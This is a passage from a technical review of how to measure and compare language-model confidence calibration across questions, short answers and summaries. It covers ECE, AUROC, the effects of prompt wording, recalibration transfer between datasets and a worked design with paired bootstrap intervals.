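| Sequence probability combined with agreement | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

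The combined score is the best of these on every task, so there is no need to choose a different score for each one. But it hardly narrows the gap between questions and summaries, which is 0.18 for sequence probability and 0.17 for the combined score. The largest improvement is in translation.

The ranking of methods on XSum is more surprising than the improvement. Sequence probability did about twice as well as average similarity, whereas in the earlier benchmark it was close to random and sampling methods did best. The two studies share several researchers, the same software and the same dataset, and both include a version of Mistral 7B.

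The likeliest reason is the way they graded the summaries. The earlier benchmark compared each summary with a reference summary, using ROUGE-L and AlignScore. *CoCoA* used AlignScore to compare it with the article. A summary that stays close to the article's wording is both more predictable and more likely to be faithful, which would help sequence probability under the second rule but not necessarily under the first. (*CoCoA* also calculated PRR only up to the point where half of the outputs had been dropped, so its values aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

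The gap between tasks also depended on the model and on how it chose its output. In a second test, the researchers sampled several outputs and evaluated the most probable one. Sequence probability had a higher PRR on XSum than on question answering for Llama 3.1 8B (0.46 against 0.40), but a much lower one for Falcon 3 7B (0.10 against 0.34). AlignScore measures only faithfulness, so the XSum results don't show whether sequence probability can identify summaries that leave out the article's main point.

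## How should a comparison across tasks be designed and reported?

How researchers measure confidence can affect a comparison as much as the difference they want to measure. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer, the model's stated confidence in it and its correctness label fixed, and changed only how they measured token confidence. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU). In the main experiment, the models answered every question in free text.

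Token confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang put the same answer after the question alone, and then after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

| Average over the 20 combinations | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
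| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

After the bare question, the ECEs of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Changing the text shifted that difference by 0.287 and, in eight of the 20 combinations, reversed which score looked better calibrated. The AUROC of token confidence also rose in all 20, so the text must have changed which answers had high confidence, not only the overall level of confidence. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same effect.

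Most of the change came from the instruction. When the instruction was to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, stated confidence no longer led in AUROC. A chat model given only a question probably tends to reply in a sentence, so the one-word reply "Paris" is unlikely even if the model's confidence in that answer is high. This complicates comparisons across tasks, because exam questions, short-answer questions and summaries need different instructions.

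### Why the grading rule mattered in only one context

By default, Kim and Kang accepted an answer if it contained the reference or the reference contained it. Switching to exact match changed the difference in ECE by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. These figures exclude TruthfulQA, where almost no answer matches exactly. The two changes differ in size because the effect of switching depends on whether the two confidence scores lie on the same side of accuracy.

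Suppose that a model always states a confidence of 0.80, and that the stricter rule lowers its measured accuracy from 0.50 to 0.40. With a constant score, ECE is just the distance between confidence and accuracy:

| | ECE at accuracy 0.50 | ECE at accuracy 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Token confidence after the bare question, 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt, 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

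With the bare question, token confidence is too low and stated confidence is too high. When accuracy falls by 0.10, the ECE of token confidence therefore falls by 0.10 and that of stated confidence rises by 0.10, which changes the difference between them by 0.20. With the original prompt, both scores are too high, so the fall in accuracy raises both ECEs by 0.10 and the difference stays at 0.07.

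Kim and Kang also tested SciQ and MMLU with lettered options. Changing the text before the letter moved the ECE difference by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it moved by 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ. The four models' stability may come partly from the prompt, because even the plainer of the two multiple-choice prompts told the model to give only a letter. With free text, the average change fell from 0.287 to 0.113 when the starting prompt asked only for a short guess.

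Their reporting checklist follows from these and other tests:

| What to report | What happened in the tests, on average |
|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | In the original prompt, the answer generated there had token confidence 0.187 higher than the same model's answer from another prompt |
| Whether the score belongs to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the ECE difference by 0.224 in the original prompt |
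| All the text before the scored answer | Changing it moved the ECE difference by 0.287 |
| How token probabilities are combined | Using only the first token moved it by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The grading rule and answer format | Exact match moved it by 0.181 or 0.005 |
| AUROC or a similar measure beside ECE | The AUROC difference moved by 0.189 |
| The ECE formula and its bins | Other formulas moved the ECE difference by 0.027 or less |
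| Paired confidence intervals | Of 13 apparent reversals in AUROC, only eight were statistically clear |
| The source and exact wording of any answer that the researcher supplies | On TriviaQA, replacing one correct form of an answer with another changed stated confidence by 0.114 |

The checklist covers comparisons of two confidence scores on short answers, and none of the tests involved summaries. Most of the checklist applies to summaries too, but a study of them would also have to report the quality metric, any pass mark and how it treats omissions.

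### Three ways of asking for confidence

Stated confidence depends on the form of the request, though not on token probabilities. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) had five Qwen2.5 models express their confidence on the same factual and mathematical questions in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass. In the third, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero.

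The researchers decided in advance that numbers, labels and passing should have pairwise rank correlations of at least 0.60 if they measured the same thing. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and passing, and 0.247 between labels and passing.

Low correlations were likely here because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate. But the models' choices to answer or pass were also inconsistent with their stated confidence. Under that scoring, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90%. These are small models (up to 7 billion parameters), so newer ones may be more consistent.

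Milder changes to the request have less effect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tried ten wordings of the instruction to answer, and stated confidence in the same answer had an average standard deviation of only 0.01 on SciQ and 0.02 on PopQA. This stability isn't necessarily good, since stated confidence also hardly changed when the answer changed. A comparison across tasks should therefore use one form of request throughout, and repeat the analysis with at least one quite different form.

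### Why the tasks should stay separate

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer on two tasks of equal size, and is right 90% of the time on one and 70% on the other.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Task 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both together | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The two errors cancel, as in the earlier example of one recalibration function for several tasks. If every task uses the same bins, pooling can hide errors in this way but can never exaggerate them. Let $n_t$ be the number of answers on task $t$, $n$ the total and $\mathrm{ECE}_t$ the error on that task. Then

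$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le \sum_t \frac{n_t}{n}\,\mathrm{ECE}_t,$$

because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin but can't add up to more than their separate sizes.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a pooled ECE of 0.073 on 1,065 items with several answer formats, but the average ECE across the formats was 0.143. The model was underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on those with 11 or more. The first group supplied 681 of the items, so it had the most weight in the pooled figure.

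Errors can cancel within a single task too. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined answers about computer security with a confidence between 70% and 80%. Average confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%), but accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% when it hadn't. Separate results for each task are therefore the minimum that a comparison should report.

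### Does recalibration carry over between tasks?

Recalibration needs labelled examples, which are expensive for summaries, so it would be convenient to fit a function on exam questions and use it everywhere. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested this with three sets of short factual questions. They trained a small neural network to turn a raw score into a probability of being correct, and repeated this for ten kinds of score from Ministral 3 8B. The table gives the average ECE:

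| Fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Every transfer improved on the raw scores, but this was easy to do because several of those scores, such as entropies, were never meant as probabilities. Transfers between TriviaQA and SciQ lost little. Transfers to and from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and things, did worse.

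Fedorova and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and used P(True) throughout, with Qwen3-8B as the model. These are the Brier scores after a simple recalibration by bins:

| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| MMLU | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
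| TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| PopQA | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| *Model's accuracy* | *83%* | *75%* | *62%* | *21%* |

Five of the 12 transfers were worse than doing nothing, and all five involved PopQA. Format doesn't explain the pattern well. A function from multiple-choice MMLU improved the short answers of TriviaQA, while a function from PopQA, which also has short answers, made them worse. Accuracy fits better: a function fitted where 83% of answers are right will tend to give far too much confidence where 21% are. (Fedorova and colleagues graded the short answers by exact match, so the true accuracies are probably higher.)

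Transfer was safer when it also used the question's topic and visible features of the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed doubt or corrected itself. With this information, 11 of the 12 transfers beat the raw scores.

Other results also indicate that the direction of the error matters. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that recalibration functions improved the results for every pair of datasets, and notes that a function with a strong correction transfers well if both datasets have errors in the same direction. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), functions fitted on GSM8K's word problems improved calibration on a harder version, but functions fitted on the harder version generally made calibration on GSM8K worse.

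Only one of these studies included summaries. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked language models to state the probability that another model's response was correct, on eight tasks that included MMLU, reading comprehension, code and dialogue summaries. They fitted functions on one task, tested them on another, and counted how often the Brier score got worse:

| Recalibration | Share of 448 transfers that got worse |
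|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 examples from the target task | 9% |

Sixteen labelled examples from the right task did at least as well as borrowing from another task, but the difference between 13% and 9% is well within the uncertainty. Each test used only 24 responses, and the labels for summaries came mostly from word overlap, so the study provides little evidence about summaries. The difference in accuracy between two tasks predicted the harm from borrowing only weakly, and the relationship nearly vanished when Afrin and Shihab switched to responses from another model, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that a function will transfer.

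Using the same questions isn't enough for a fair comparison if the prompt changes. Kim and Kang fitted functions to token confidence measured after one of their two texts, then applied them to confidence in the same answers measured after the other. With isotonic regression, this raised the Brier score by 0.12 to 0.15 compared with a function fitted to confidence after that second text.

### A worked design

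Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether ten models rank differently for calibration on multiple-choice questions, short answers and summaries. The researcher could take 500 long articles and choose two facts from each, which gives 1,000 facts. The model receives the article every time and has to supply the same fact in three formats:

| Format | Request | Response | Statement to check |
|---|---|---|---|
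| Multiple choice | When did climbers first reach the summit of Everest? (four dates) | "C" | Climbers first reached the summit of Everest in 1953. |
| Short answer | The same question without the dates | "29 May 1953" | The same |
| Summary | Summarise the article in five sentences and include when climbers first reached the summit | Five sentences, one of which gives 1953 | The same |

All three tasks should test the same facts, so that differences in subject can't explain the results. Each fact should have a single answer, because *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that accuracy rises but confidence falls as the number of valid answers grows. Fixing the facts makes the summarisation task less realistic, since a summariser normally has to decide what is important. The design can therefore measure whether confidence in a summary's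 claims is calibrated, but not whether the summary includes the important facts.

The answer options will still make the multiple-choice questions easier, so the hard-easy effect alone could produce a difference between formats. The researcher should prepare easy and hard wrong options, include articles of different lengths, and compare the formats both overall and where their accuracy is similar. This design multiplies the number of responses to collect.

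The researcher should measure confidence the same way in all three formats. After each response, the researcher asks in the same conversation whether the statement is true according to the article, and uses the probability the model gives to "True", P(True), as the confidence. Unlike the probability of the top option in a four-option question, P(True) can fall below 0.25. The question belongs in the same conversation because identical statements would get identical scores in a fresh one, and any effect of the format on confidence would disappear. If some models don't reveal token probabilities, the researcher should ask *every* model for a percentage instead.

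Turning a letter or a sentence into a standard statement can also change the model's confidence, because confidence in a correct answer can depend on its wording, as Kim and Kang found on TriviaQA. Using the same method throughout may also suit some formats better than others. According to *CritiCal* (2025), asking how uncertain a question is gave lower ECEs on open-ended questions, while asking for confidence in the specific answer worked better on multiple choice. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a model's checks of its own answers depend on the prompt's wording in some settings, especially on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Testing three wordings of the request would show how much the ranking depends on the wording, but would mean running that step three times.

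**People should check a sample of the grading from each format.** A language model can compare each statement with the known fact, but people should check both that comparison and the conversion of the response into a statement. The samples should be separate because a high overall agreement rate can hide a less reliable grader. Ghosh and colleagues audited 200 grades and found that people agreed with 195 (97.5%), but all five errors came from the one grader that handled symbolic mathematics, which was right only about 90% of the time. Checking 200 responses per format would take 600 human judgements, and an estimated error rate of 10% would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

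A comparison should report AUROC as well as ECE, because the score with the lower ECE can be the less useful one. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every score, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068). But stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, and its *resolution*, which measures how much accuracy varies between the bins, was half that of agreement. Agreement also had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Measuring AUROC requires a fair number of wrong answers, so the facts can't all be easy.

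A comparison should include a baseline that gives every answer in a format the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on separate facts in that format. This requires a few extra labels and shows what score is possible without any information about individual answers. The baseline can be hard to beat: on MMLU, a constant equal to Qwen3-8B's accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.139, while P(True), recalibrated on MMLU by Fedorova and colleagues, scored only slightly better, at 0.137.

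Xia and colleagues simulated a stronger baseline that uses each question's difficulty but ignores the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, so a model can have a good AUROC without being able to recognise its own mistakes. A practical version could use the average confidence of the other nine models in their own answers to the same question, which would require no new responses.

Every model and format should have the same number of answers, because chance raises ECE more in small samples. If a summary omits its fact or a response is unreadable, the researcher has to drop that fact from all three formats and all ten models. The dropped facts are probably harder than average, which makes the remaining set too easy, so the researcher should also report the number of omissions and unreadable responses for each model. With 1,000 facts, the noise in ECE is still several points, and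 halving it would take about 4,000 facts.

**Paired bootstrap intervals on ranks.** All the models answer questions about the same articles, so the intervals should take account of this:

1. Draw 500 articles at random with replacement, and keep both facts from each, in every format and for every model.
2. Recompute each model's ECE and AUROC in each format, and rank the models.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
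4. For each model and format, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks. Do the same for the difference in ECE and AUROC between each pair of models.

Drawing whole articles matters because facts from the same article aren't independent. Pairing removes much of the noise from an unusually hard set of articles, since such a set affects all the models. The researcher can then say that two models change places if the first is better in one format and worse in another, and the interval for the difference excludes zero in both formats. Kim and Kang apply the same rule to their reversals.

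This computation is quick, but the intervals may be wide. If several models have similar ECEs, their ranks could range over half the table, and a reversal that looks large in the point estimates will often fail the test. Resampling also inflates small ECEs, so the intervals on differences are more trustworthy than those on single values. Ten models make 45 pairs, and each pair can change order between any two of the three formats, which gives 135 possible reversals. A few could pass the test by chance unless the researcher names the important ones in advance or uses a stricter threshold.
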